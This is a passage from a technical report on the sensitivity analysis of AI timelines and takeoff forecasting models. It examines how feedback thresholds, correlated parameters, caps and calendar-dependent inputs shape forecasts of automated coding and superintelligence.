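In the AI Futures Model, early milestones tend to come with fast takeoffs, which matters for policy because governments would have the least time to prepare in runs with both. The filtered runs described earlier, from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, used Eli Lifland's parameters. In 17 percent of all runs, and in 35 percent of those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, research taste alone would make progress accelerate at least as strongly as in the forecasters' previous model, which was behind their *AI 2027* scenario. By Bayes' rule, runs with this strong acceleration are about 2.6 times as likely as the others to reach the milestone in 2027. If the chance of a superhuman coder in 2027 were 10 percent, the chance of getting both would be 3.5 percent, whereas multiplying the two overall probabilities would give 1.7 percent.

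The link comes partly from the equations and partly from the correlation that the developers specified between progress in coding and progress in research taste. Progress in coding helps set the date of the milestones, and progress in research taste helps set the speed of takeoff. The announcement doesn't give the size of the correlation. Rerunning the model with the correlation set to zero would show how much of the rise from 17 to 35 percent comes from the equations.

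The length of takeoff also depends on when it starts. In a comment on the announcement, Kwa noticed that changing a parameter for the growth of time horizons lengthened takeoff from 2.7 years to more than four, although the parameter was supposed to affect only the period before the Automated Coder. One of the developers suspected that a later takeoff was slower because computing power would be growing more slowly by then. To test this, the developer delayed the Automated Coder to around the end of 2039 in two ways, and superintelligence followed four years and two months later both times. The developer later added that these parameters can also affect takeoff through the pace of coding automation, but still guessed that compute growth mattered more.

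Daniel Kokotajlo's own parameters also produce the link, but he isn't sure that it runs in the right direction. He suggests that takeoff might be extremely fast if AI arrives late, because companies would have accumulated vast computing power by then. The first methods to reach the milestone would probably also use that power inefficiently, leaving room for rapid improvement. This is consistent with the developer's test, since a company can own an enormous stock of chips while adding to it slowly.

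The direction of the correlation between AI's arrival date and takeoff speed may depend on why AI is delayed. If AI is late because every improvement is hard to find, a slow takeoff is likely. If it is late because researchers lacked one key idea, finding it could set off a fast one. A single correlation coefficient would average these two cases and describe neither, so it would be better to make the reason for the delay a parameter, as with the overstated survey.

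Dependence also affects how to read published medians. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland put the median date of the Automated Coder at about 2032 and that of AI matching top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks at 2035, yet his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. He explained that adding two long-tailed distributions pushes the later median back. If earlier Automated Coder dates always came with faster takeoffs, in perfect order, the medians would add, and the two median dates would also be about 1.25 years apart. Readers therefore can't work out the length of takeoff by subtracting one median date from the other, and need the length from each model run instead.

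Kwa's eight-parameter model for METR specifies hardly any dependence between parameters. He drew the inputs independently, including the combined returns to labour and compute and labour's share of that total. The model converts these two inputs into separate returns to labour and to compute, which are therefore dependent, with a correlation of about −0.65 if both input distributions peak at the middle of their ranges. Assuming independence is sensible here because Kwa applied it to the quantities he could judge separately.

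Independence is harder to defend between the share of AI research that AI had already automated by January 2026 and the speed at which further efficiency gains raise that share. As in the uplift formula, someone who thinks AI had automated less than reported should also expect slower automation afterward. Both beliefs delay 99 percent automation, so Kwa's independent draws probably make the range of dates too narrow.

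The model has no separate parameters for research taste, so it can't show a link between early dates and fast takeoff. Kwa treats early research taste as continuous with the planning involved in coding, and has suggested that the two skills may be ends of one spectrum, from small tasks to large ones. If so, the AI Futures Project should correlate the two rates of progress very strongly or replace them with one.

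## Why does feedback make some parameters decisive?

A parameter in a feedback loop acts again on every round, so a small change in its value can decide whether progress keeps speeding up or fades away. In a model without feedback, the parameter affects the output only once.

### The threshold in the Jones equation

The Jones equation, named after the economist Charles Jones, describes how research improves a technology. For AI, the technology is software efficiency, S, meaning how much useful AI work a fixed amount of computing power can do:

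S′ = R × S^(1−β)

S′ is the rate at which S rises, R is research effort, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing S′ by S gives the growth rate, R × S^(−β). With β = 0.5, the same effort produces half as much percentage growth once S has quadrupled.

Feedback enters when AI does the research, because better software then supplies more research effort. Suppose effort grows as S^λ, where λ is low if extra AI researchers mostly duplicate each other's work. The equation becomes

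S′ = c × S^(1+λ−β)

where c is the growth rate when S = 1. The growth rate at any later point is c × S^(λ−β). Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller.

The table shows how many years S takes to grow a million-fold if c is 1 per year.

| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.4 | 13.8 | 29.8 | 74.2 |
| λ = 0.5 | 7.5 | 13.8 | 29.8 |
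| λ = 0.6 | 4.7 | 7.5 | 13.8 |

Raising λ from 0.4 to 0.5 saves about 6 years if β is 0.4, 16 years if β is 0.5, and 44 years if β is 0.6. The effect of λ depends on β, which means the parameters interact. Only the difference between them matters, so raising both by the same amount has no effect.

The outcomes diverge further after that. With λ − β = 0.1, S reaches a million after 7.5 years and infinity after 10. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

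Researchers often express the same threshold as a ratio, r = λ/β, with acceleration if r is above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. All are above the threshold, but they come from limited historical data and are substantially uncertain.

### The threshold as a series of doublings

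Suppose the first doubling of S takes time T, and each later doubling takes b times as long as the one before. If b is below 1, infinitely many doublings take a finite time:

T + bT + b²T + … = T/(1 − b)

The total is 2T for b = 0.5 and 10T for b = 0.9, and it grows without limit for b = 1. In the Jones equation, b equals 2^(β−λ), so b is below 1 exactly when λ is greater than β.

Small errors in b matter most near the threshold. Raising b by 0.01 adds 0.04T to the total if b starts at 0.5, 1.1T if it starts at 0.9, and 50T if it starts at 0.98.

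This can ruin a Monte Carlo average. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that if λ − β might be arbitrarily close to zero, the average wait until infinity is infinite, even if every run eventually reaches it. Suppose λ − β is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4, and c is still 1 per year. The wait is 1/(λ − β) years, with a median of 5. But in 10,000 runs, the slowest typically takes about 25,000 years, which alone adds 2.5 years to the average. More runs don't help, because they tend to include even slower cases. The variance is also infinite, so Sobol indices for this date don't exist, although software will still output values for them. Medians still work, and so do yes-or-no outputs such as arrival by 2035.

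Li and colleagues also replaced smooth progress with improvements that arrive at random times. In their model, chance affects when the explosion happens but not whether it does. For illustration, they took λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assumed that each improvement doubles S and that the first takes 4.5 months on average. S then reaches infinity after 19 months on average, but 90 percent of runs take between about 10 and 32 months. All the parameters are fixed in this calculation, so no sensitivity index could attribute that spread to any of them. The spread would be smaller if progress came from many small improvements instead of a few large ones.

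### Superexponential time horizons

A series of shrinking doublings can also appear in a model without any AI-driven research. In the AI Futures Model, the doubling difficulty growth factor sets how much effective compute each doubling of the time horizon takes relative to the one before. A value below 1 makes the horizon grow superexponentially, or faster than any steady exponential trend. In his note for METR, Kwa reports that changing this parameter alone could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He thinks time horizon is too poorly defined to estimate the parameter well, and that rough estimates of uplift would give tighter forecasts. Later in 2026, the forecasters stopped relying on time horizon alone.

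The earlier timelines model behind *AI 2027* had a simpler version of this parameter. The model began with an AI that could complete 15-minute tasks 80 percent of the time, and the first doubling of that task length took 4.5 months. In about 45 percent of runs, each further doubling took 10 percent less time than the last.

In June 2025 the blogger and computational physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, pointed out that the horizon in such runs becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user had lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The median did move, to 2035, because more than half the runs used slower growth curves.

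*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts the arithmetic but argues that the test was wrong, because the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. On this view, if today's horizon is shorter than measured, AI is at an earlier point on the curve, where progress is slower. A user who shortens the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the present doubling time.

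The table shows how this changes the wait in months. The calculation assumes that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of 20,000 hours, or about ten working years, and leaves out any help from AI in research.

| Growth of the horizon | Start at 15 minutes | Start at 7.5 minutes | Start at 15 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 73 | 78 | 234 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time, first takes 4.5 months | 37 | 38 | 45 |
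| Same curve, with the first doubling lengthened to match | 37 | 42 | about 1,950 |

Which row applies depends on why the starting horizon is wrong. If the test tasks make every AI's horizon look twice as long as it is, the measured doubling time is still 4.5 months, and the second row applies. If only the latest measurement is too high, recent growth was also slower than it seemed, and the answer is closer to the third row's. The forecasters are right that the two parameters can be linked, but users of their published model had to link them themselves.

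A second problem that titotal found, more serious for sensitivity analysis, is that the forecasters fixed the 10 percent reduction in every run. A variance-based analysis of those runs would have given this parameter a sensitivity index of zero, although titotal considers it one of the most influential in the model.

The case for superexponential growth is mostly conceptual. The forecasters measure tasks by how long humans take, so they argue that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. The horizon could reach infinity at a finite level of effective compute only if it grew superexponentially. They also argue that long tasks all draw on similar skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that can handle month-long projects has little more to learn for year-long ones. But titotal doubts this, because training data contain far fewer examples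 of long projects than of short ones.

Lifland tried to estimate the parameter by intuitively comparing the difficulty of different doublings. Comparing tasks lasting hours with tasks lasting weeks implied 0.93, and comparing weeks with years implied 0.7. If the trend is constant in time, the time horizon would become infinite at 14T with the first value and 3.3T with the second. Both estimates support acceleration, but at different rates. The AI Futures Model uses a median of 0.92.

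Past data can't settle the question yet. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's time-horizon measurements, and both matched the data almost equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

When run backwards, the model implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66 percent faster than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30 percent. The forecasters traced the mismatch to a bug in how the model increased AI's contribution to research. Fixing it moved the model's median date for a superhuman coder nine months later.

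### How large could a software explosion be?

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start their simulation when AI can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Computing power then stays constant, and only software improves. They treat three parameters as the main drivers and sample a fourth, p, which corresponds to λ above.

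| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel research labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The distance is equally likely to be anywhere in its range. The other three have log-uniform distributions, so every doubling within the range is equally likely. Each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, and r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits.

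The parameter r determines whether progress accelerates and for how long. At the median of 1.2, acceleration ends after a sixth of the distance to the limits, measured in powers of ten. At 3.6, it continues for 72 percent of the distance. The strength of the acceleration also depends on p. Although r is similar in both cases, Davidson and Houlden's medians give b, the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one, a starting value of 0.97, while Li and colleagues' values give 0.76. Without a ceiling, all the doublings together would take 29 times as long as the first with Davidson and Houlden's medians, and 4.2 times as long with Li and colleagues' values.

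Davidson and Houlden reached their median r by using their judgement to adjust 1.4, an estimate for computer vision. They raised it to 4 to allow for better capabilities and for improvements made after initial training. They then cut it to 1.7 because computing power would no longer grow, and to 1.2 because researchers would already have found the easier improvements. With their range, r is above 1 in 58 percent of draws. If they had stopped at 1.7 and kept the range proportionally as wide, r would have been above 1 in 74 percent of draws. The last adjustment, which is uncertain, therefore lowers the probability of acceleration by 16 percentage points.

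The analysis sampled r and p independently instead of sampling β, because its best evidence is about r. Data on how much software improves when research inputs grow constrain the ratio r = λ/β much more tightly than either λ or β alone, so a higher estimate of λ should come with a higher estimate of β. Drawing λ and β independently would ignore this correlation and produce many values of r that the data make unlikely.

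The table compares their results with a case that has no feedback after the initial speed-up, so software improves at a steady pace until it reaches its limits. The steady-pace figures follow from the ranges above and Davidson and Houlden's assumption that software has recently provided half of AI progress.

| AI progress at recent rates | Davidson and Houlden's model | Steady pace |
|---|---|---|
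| At least 3 years within 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 3 years within 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years within 1 year | 18% | 10% |
| At least 10 years within 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Feedback hardly affects the probability of the first result, because runs that accelerate and runs that slow down roughly cancel out. That probability depends mainly on the initial speed-up, which the forecasters based partly on a survey of five researchers. Feedback matters much more for the extreme outcomes, and the last one is impossible without it. Predicting whether AI progress will triple therefore mainly requires a good estimate of the initial speed-up, but predicting whether a decade of progress will happen in a few months also requires a good estimate of r.

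Davidson and Houlden call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and trust its results to one significant figure at most. The model combines all software progress into one number, so enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that in this kind of model some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

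### What weakens the loop

Computing power may limit progress if AI researchers need it for experiments. The key parameter is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra research labour can make up for scarce computing power. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), if σ is below 1, extra labour can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. Software progress alone then keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find, meaning that β is negative. If σ is 1, the condition for continued acceleration is much weaker, and λ matters again.

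But progress can still be fast below the threshold. Suppose labour and computing power start with equal weight in research, and only labour grows. With σ = 0.5, research effort can at most double. With σ = 0.87, which corresponds to the AI Futures Model's median, it can rise about a hundredfold. Neither case allows endless acceleration, so an analyst who recorded only whether an explosion occurs would miss this difference.

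The evidence on computing power is mixed. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data rule out a software-only explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow that much, because researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments.

Training new models also takes time, and the longest runs currently last three months or more. Davidson and Houlden tested a version in which developers spend part of each software improvement on making training faster. Their median guess was that software would double five times before its pace of improvement doubled, or six times with retraining included. The probability of three years' progress in one year was 57 percent with retraining and 56 percent without it. The probability may not have fallen because retraining also softens the slowdown in simulations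 where progress is slowing.

A fixed delay has a stronger effect in theory. Li and colleagues proved that if every improvement takes a fixed time to enter use, however short, S never reaches infinity in a finite time. S can still grow extremely fast. With r = 1.39 and a three-month delay, the number of digits in S would eventually almost quadruple each year.

In Kwa's model for METR, AI never automates quite all research, and the tasks left to people limit progress. Once AI does nearly everything, research effort grows approximately as S^(αv), where α is the return to labour and v is the speed of automation. The highest value of αv in his ranges is 0.35/1.5 = 0.23, while the lowest β is 0.3. Feedback is therefore below the threshold in every run, and progress stays fast only because computing power and the human workforce also grow. This helps to explain why even the most influential parameters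 in his ranking move the median date by only a few years.

Physical limits must eventually end any software explosion. Davidson and Houlden make r fall by the same amount with each doubling, but admit that this assumption could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse early because further progress needs huge experiments, or hold up until software is close to its limits. The range for the distance to those limits doesn't cover this uncertainty, which is about how returns change before software reaches them.

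### Models that can end in different states

A threshold can divide a model's runs into two groups with little in common, and an average over all the runs may describe neither. Climate economics offers a way to analyse such a model. *Sensitivity Analysis of an Integrated Climate-Economic Model* (Bolker, Grasselli and Holmes, 2021) studies an economy with Goodwin–Keen dynamics, in which profits drive investment, investment drives employment, and employment drives wages, which reduce profits. Firms borrow when profits don't cover their investment, and interest on the debt reduces profits further.

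This economy can settle into steady growth with high employment, oscillate, or collapse as debt explodes and employment falls towards zero. To map these outcomes, Bolker and colleagues ran the model at points from a Sobol sequence and classified each run by its final employment, wages and debt. The markup, which is how much firms add to labour costs when setting prices, largely determined the outcome. The starting state mattered too, and a higher markup let the economy recover from a wider range of poor starting conditions.

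They then drew 1,000 sets of parameters from probability distributions and analysed the runs in two steps. The first step was to find what separates good outcomes from bad ones, with employment above 40 percent in 2100 counting as good. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each parameter changes the odds of an outcome:

log[p / (1 − p)] = a₀ + a₁x₁ + … + aₖxₖ

Here p is the probability of a good outcome, and the x's are the parameters, rescaled to make their coefficients comparable. The second step used only the good runs and measured each parameter's partial rank correlation with employment, which is its rank correlation after allowing for the other parameters.

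The two steps gave different results. In the economic model without climate change, the markup had by far the largest effect on whether the economy collapsed. Among the economies that survived, how fully workers allowed for inflation when bargaining over wages mattered about as much as the markup, but in the opposite direction. Adding climate damage and climate policy increased the effects of the climate parameters to levels comparable to those of the economic parameters in both steps.

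The same procedure would suit Davidson and Houlden's model. The first step would identify the runs that accelerate, which are exactly those with r above 1, so the initial speed-up would have no effect. In the second step, which covers only the accelerating runs, the initial speed-up would matter a great deal, because doubling it makes everything happen twice as fast.

The second step needs care because, as in Monte Carlo filtering, selecting runs can create correlations between parameters. If an analyst draws λ and β independently and keeps only the runs that accelerate, a high β will appear mostly alongside a high λ. An analyst using a simple rank correlation might then conclude that a high β does little harm, because the runs in which it stopped the acceleration have been removed. Partial correlations reduce this problem.

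## Why do changed parameters interact unexpectedly?

Changing several parameters of a model at once sometimes has the opposite effect from what people expect. This can happen because of feedback thresholds, because two parameters feed the same intermediate calculation, or because one parameter delays a milestone to a year in which other inputs have different values. Many of these surprises involve no interaction in the strict sense, so a test for interactions won't find them.

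### Harder full automation, earlier investment

In the Full Takeoff Model, Davidson put the requirement for full automation at 10³⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). He calls the ratio between that and the requirement for 20 percent automation the "effective FLOP gap". His best guess for the gap in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* is 10⁴, so 20 percent automation needs 10³² operations.

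Suppose a user decides that the hardest tasks need much larger training runs than Davidson thought, but hasn't changed their mind about the easier tasks. They raise the requirement for full automation to 10³⁹ and the gap between 20 percent and full automation to 10⁷, which leaves the requirement for 20 percent automation at 10³². A gap of 10⁷ is within Davidson's distribution, which runs from one to nine powers of ten, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*.

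AI automates 6 percent of tasks about two and a half years earlier than before, although the user would expect the early stages of automation to arrive at the same time. In the model, investors recognize AI's economic potential at that point, so the surge in investment also comes earlier.

One critic found the explanation in the code that Epoch AI wrote for the model. The code calculates

unit = gap^(1/7)

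and divides the requirement for full automation by a power of this number. The power is 4 for 50 percent automation, 7 for 20 percent, 8.5 for 10 percent, 9.5 for 5 percent and 10.5 for the very easiest tasks. The table gives the results as powers of ten, so 32 means 10³² operations.

| Share of tasks automated | Davidson's best guess | After the change, original code | After the change, critic's code |
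|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36 | 39 | 39 |
| 50% | 33.7 | 35 | 36.7 |
| 20% | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 10% | 31.1 | 30.5 | 31.1 |
| 5% | 30.6 | 29.5 | 30.6 |
| Easiest tasks | 30 | 28.5 | 30 |

The code uses Davidson's compromise, described earlier, of making the step below 20 percent half the size of the step above it. Widening the upper step from 4 to 7 powers of ten therefore widens the lower one from 2 to 3.5. The 20 percent level stays fixed, so the requirements for all lower levels of automation fall, by about tenfold for 6 percent automation.

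The effect persists even when 20 percent automation also becomes harder. Starting from Kokotajlo's settings for the model, the critic raised the requirement for full automation from 3 × 10²⁹ to 10³³ and the gap from 10² to 10⁵. This more than triples the requirement for 20 percent automation, but the surge still comes earlier because the requirement for 6 percent automation falls to about a third of its original value.

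The critic wrote replacement formulas that make the levels below 20 percent fixed fractions of the 20 percent requirement:

10 percent: 0.139 × (top / gap)

5 percent: 0.0373 × (top / gap)

Easiest tasks: 0.01 × (top / gap)

Here "top" is the requirement for full automation. With Davidson's best guesses, these give the same values as the original code, but the early milestones do not move after the change.

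The link also produces odd results in the other direction. Suppose 20 percent automation still needs 10³² operations, but a clever trick is then enough to automate everything else, so the gap is close to 1. The original code then sets the requirement for even the easiest tasks at about 10³² operations. The investment surge comes three years later than in the baseline, and full automation comes only a little over a year earlier. With the critic's formulas, the timing of the surge doesn't change, and full automation comes 3.4 years earlier.

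Davidson defended the original link, arguing that if tasks are closely bunched in difficulty above the 20 percent level, then, other things equal, they are probably closely bunched below it too. The critic replied that the gap is a separate parameter because the bunching might differ between milestones.

Each view is right for some users. Those who widen the gap because tasks in general seem to differ greatly in difficulty for AI should want the lower step to widen too, but those who widen it because of a problem specific to the hardest tasks should not. A separate parameter for the lower step would let users choose, but they would have to estimate one more number.

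The critic's code doesn't test the link in isolation, though, because it also changes the rule for setting the 50 percent level. It puts that level at 10³⁶·⁷, about fifty times higher than the original code does. Takeoff lasts 11 years with the critic's code and about 8.6 with the original, and some of that difference must come from the new rule, which is unrelated to the disputed link.

### When slower takeoff means later full automation

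Davidson concluded from the model that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff brings full automation earlier, because AI starts helping with research sooner.

The same critic reversed this result by making three changes while leaving the requirement at 10³⁶. The critic widened the gap from 10⁴ to 10⁷, lowered a parameter for labour substitution in research from −0.5 to −1.25, and switched off the option of making up for a smaller training run by using more computing power to run the AI. Takeoff was slower, and full automation came later than in the baseline.

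The substitution parameter, ρ, sets how far plentiful labour on some research tasks can make up for scarce labour on others. In a simple version of the formula, AI takes over a share f of equally important tasks and can do unlimited amounts of them, while people move to the remaining tasks. Research output can then rise at most by a factor of

(1 − f)^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

If AI does half the tasks, the limit is 8 for ρ = −0.5 and about 3.5 for ρ = −1.25.

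The critic argues for changing all three parameters because the same cause might affect them all. If AI is hard to fit into real work, the later tasks are harder to automate, which makes takeoff slow. The same difficulty makes AI a poorer substitute for people in research and makes AI that is expensive to run unprofitable. Someone who expects a slow takeoff for this reason should change all three parameters, not just the gap.

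This effect comes from correlation between parameters and doesn't require them to interact. A wider gap brings full automation forward and the other two changes push it back, so the net effect can go in either direction even in a purely additive model. Davidson's statement is still true of the model, but applying it to the world requires an argument that whatever slows takeoff doesn't also delay full automation by another route. The critic says that Davidson never made that argument.

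The example doesn't show that the reversal is likely, and the critic doesn't insist on the particular values. Davidson's lesson still holds if the gap is wide for other reasons. For example, AI might automate the first 20 percent of tasks very early because it has advantages that people lack, such as a vast memory and the ability to work without sleep. That would widen the gap without making AI worse at helping with research.

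Davidson also reported that it was hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years from the model unless full automation needed at least 10³⁸ operations. The critic's counterexample is a scenario where AI automates the easy tasks, good training data for the others run short, and disappointed investors pull out. Takeoff could then last decades even if full automation needed little computing power in principle. No slider in the model represents a data shortage, so no combination of sliders would produce this scenario. Davidson separately argued, without relying on the model, that AI is improving so fast that if ten more years aren't enough, the remaining tasks must be very hard. But this argument assumes that progress stays fast, and a data shortage would slow it down.

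### Why a parameter for time horizons changed takeoff

Kwa's surprising result in the AI Futures Model, described earlier, came from changing only one parameter. When he raised the doubling difficulty growth factor from 0.90 to 1.00, takeoff lengthened from 2.7 years to over four years.

One of the developers suspected that the cause was slower growth in computing power at later dates. If so, any change that delayed the Automated Coder to the same date should give the same takeoff. The developer's full set of tests is in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

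| What the developer changed | Automated Coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty factor to 0.99 | January 2040 | March 2044 |
| Present doubling time to 9.5 months | December 2039 | February 2044 |
| Horizon required for the Automated Coder to its maximum, difficulty factor to 0.95 | July 2038 | August 2042 |
| The same, with the present doubling time at 6 months | August 2040 | November 2044 |

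Takeoff takes about four years in every row. But the developer then noticed a second possible cause, the pace of coding automation.

In this version of the model, the time horizon is used only to set the effective compute that the Automated Coder requires. The model then fits a curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. The curve has to match today's coding uplift and reach 100 percent at the Automated Coder, so a higher compute requirement flattens it. For simplicity, suppose the curve is a straight line on a log scale of compute, and AI does 30 percent of coding tasks today. If AI needs 10⁴ times more effective compute to do them all, it would do 65 percent after a hundredfold increase. If it needs 10⁸ times more, it would do only 47.5 percent at that point. The curve's shape also affects how efficient AI is at each coding task when takeoff begins,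 so it could affect takeoff too.

The same-date tests can't distinguish this explanation from slower compute growth. All the parameters in the table act through a single number, the effective compute required for the Automated Coder. Two runs that reach the milestone on the same date must have nearly the same requirement, and so nearly the same automation curve. Their takeoffs would match under either explanation. The tests do establish that the effect passes through the requirement, which rules out a stray use of the time horizon in the takeoff equations. The developer said it would take more work to find out which cause had the larger effect.

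Slower compute growth could be enough to lengthen takeoff. A summary of Davidson's report on the website of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) splits computing power into power per dollar and dollars spent. Effective compute therefore grows at the sum of the rates for software, chips and spending. For illustration, suppose software improves by 0.5 powers of ten a year, chips improve by 0.2 and spending grows by 0.5. Crossing a 10⁴ gap in effective compute then takes 4/1.2 ≈ 3.3 years. If takeoff starts after spending has levelled off, it takes 4/0.7 ≈ 5.7 years, even though no takeoff parameter has changed.

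Changed parameters can interact unexpectedly in any model whose inputs depend on the date. The AI Futures Model, for example, uses year-by-year projections of the leading company's computing power and staff. Any change that delays a milestone also moves the period after it to later years of those projections.

### Recalibration, caps and changed meanings

Changing a parameter can also have unexpected effects when the model is fitted to present data. If the model has to reproduce today's observed rate of progress, raising the parameter for how much AI already helps increases the share of that progress attributed to AI and reduces the share attributed to people. The present rate stays the same, and the change affects only later progress.

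Mistakes in this matching are hard to notice. In its 2026 update, the AI Futures Project describes a shortcut it had to remove. It had calibrated its model as if present progress were what people would achieve without AI, which was roughly true until AI began to help noticeably. Suppose that time horizon doubles three times a year and the Automated Coder is 12 doublings away. Suppose also that effective compute grows tenfold a year, but would grow only eightfold without AI. With the shortcut, three doublings are matched to eightfold growth, so the Automated Coder appears to need 8⁴ = 4,096 times today's effective compute instead of 10⁴. The simulation includes AI's help, so it reaches that level in 3.6 years instead of four. The more AI help a user assumed, the larger this error would have been.

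The update also made the effect of some parameters depend on a menu choice. If the user forecasts from time horizon, the horizon trend sets the effective compute required for the Automated Coder, and today's uplift changes only the shape of the curve leading up to that milestone. If the user forecasts from uplift, the model calculates that requirement from today's uplift and its growth rate, so changing today's uplift also changes how much effective compute the milestone requires.

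Caps and floors can make an important parameter look irrelevant. One of the forecasters thought the model produced too many very long takeoffs, so they randomly assigned each run a maximum takeoff of ten years, five years or two years, or no maximum. Each run also had a one-in-four chance of getting a six-month minimum. In a run with a two-year cap, a parameter change that would lengthen takeoff from three years to six has no effect, because the cap reduces both to two. If changing another parameter shortened takeoff from three years to one, the first parameter would start to matter.

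Users sometimes change what a parameter means without noticing. When Kokotajlo replaced the superexponential trend in time horizon with an exponential one, the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. But he doubted that he should have kept his other parameters fixed. On the natural definition, an AI has a horizon of one month if it is the better choice for coding tasks much shorter than that and a person is the better choice for much longer ones. With that definition, an exponential trend never leads to an AI that beats people at tasks of every length. Anyone who assumes an exponential trend therefore needs another definition of horizon, and so a new estimate of the horizon that the Automated Coder requires.

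Davidson's advice on new kinds of work has the same difficulty. The Full Takeoff Model covers the cognitive tasks that people did in 2022. Davidson suggested that users who expect the economy to create new tasks that AI can't do should lower ρ and count those tasks in the requirement for full automation. The critic objected that the requirement would then depend on the date, since a longer takeoff leaves more time for new tasks to appear. The user would have to forecast the length of takeoff to choose an input to a model that forecasts the length of takeoff. The critic also thinks such inconsistencies are harder to catch in a complicated model. Kwa made a similar point when he explained his simpler model for METR, saying that complex models can be more accurate but also more sensitive to their assumptions and harder to understand.

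### The 2×2 test

The simplest test for an interaction between two changes takes four runs: one with neither change, one with each change alone, and one with both. Call the results Y₀₀, Y₁₀, Y₀₁ and Y₁₁, where the first digit is 1 if the analyst has made change A and the second is 1 if the analyst has made change B. The interaction is

Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀

The interaction between A and B is the effect of A when B is also present, minus the effect of A alone. It is zero if the effects are additive.

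For example, suppose takeoff lasts one year, two changes would each add 0.8 years, and a cap limits takeoff to two years. Together the changes would extend takeoff to 2.6 years, but the cap cuts this to two, so their interaction is 2 − 1.8 − 1.8 + 1 = −0.6 years.

In the growth-rate example above, widening the gap from 10⁴ to 10⁷ lengthens takeoff from 3.3 years to 5.8, stopping the growth of spending lengthens it to 5.7, and doing both lengthens it to 10. The interaction is +1.8 years. But each change multiplies the length of takeoff by the same factor whether or not the other is made, so the interaction is zero on a log scale. An analyst should therefore say which scale the test used.

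The test gives a more surprising result when applied to the effective FLOP gap. The output here is the requirement for 5 percent automation, in powers of ten.

| | Gap of 10⁴ | Gap of 10⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation needs 10³⁶ | 30.57 | 26.50 |
| Full automation needs 10³⁹ | 33.57 | 29.50 |

The interaction is 29.50 − 33.57 − 26.50 + 30.57 = 0. Raising the requirement for full automation adds 3 whatever the gap is, and widening the gap subtracts 4.07 whatever the requirement is. The user expected the two changes to cancel because they do at the 20 percent level, where widening the gap subtracts exactly 3. The user misjudged the effect of widening the gap, and the error became visible only when the two changes were combined.

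If the result is near zero, the analyst should therefore check the separate effects, because one of them is probably not what it seemed. If the result is far from zero, the analyst should look for a product, a threshold or a cap. In both cases, the next step is to hold the suspected intermediate quantity fixed and repeat the change.

| Suspected cause | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|
| Two parameters feed the same derived quantity | The derived quantity, such as the requirement for 5 percent automation |
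| The model recalibrates to present data | The calibrated values from the baseline run |
| Other inputs change with the calendar | The growth rates of computing power and staff |
| A cap or floor | Nothing; remove the limit and run the model again |
| The parameter has a new meaning | Nothing; no run can reveal this, so the user has to write out the definitions |

In the AI Futures Model, raising the difficulty factor from 0.90 to 1.00 lengthened takeoff by at least 1.3 years when computing power and staff followed projections tied to calendar dates. The developer could identify the cause by repeating the change with computing power and staff growing at constant rates. If takeoff no longer lengthens, slower growth was the whole cause. Any lengthening that remains must come from the automation curve.

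Screening every pair of parameters is feasible. With 33 parameters and one change to each, the analyst needs one baseline run, 33 single changes and 528 pairs, or 562 runs in total. At a second per run, that takes less than ten minutes. If the four results used to calculate an interaction (the baseline, the two single changes and the pair) are averages over random draws, the analyst should use the same draws for all four. With independent draws, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of each average, which can easily hide a real effect.

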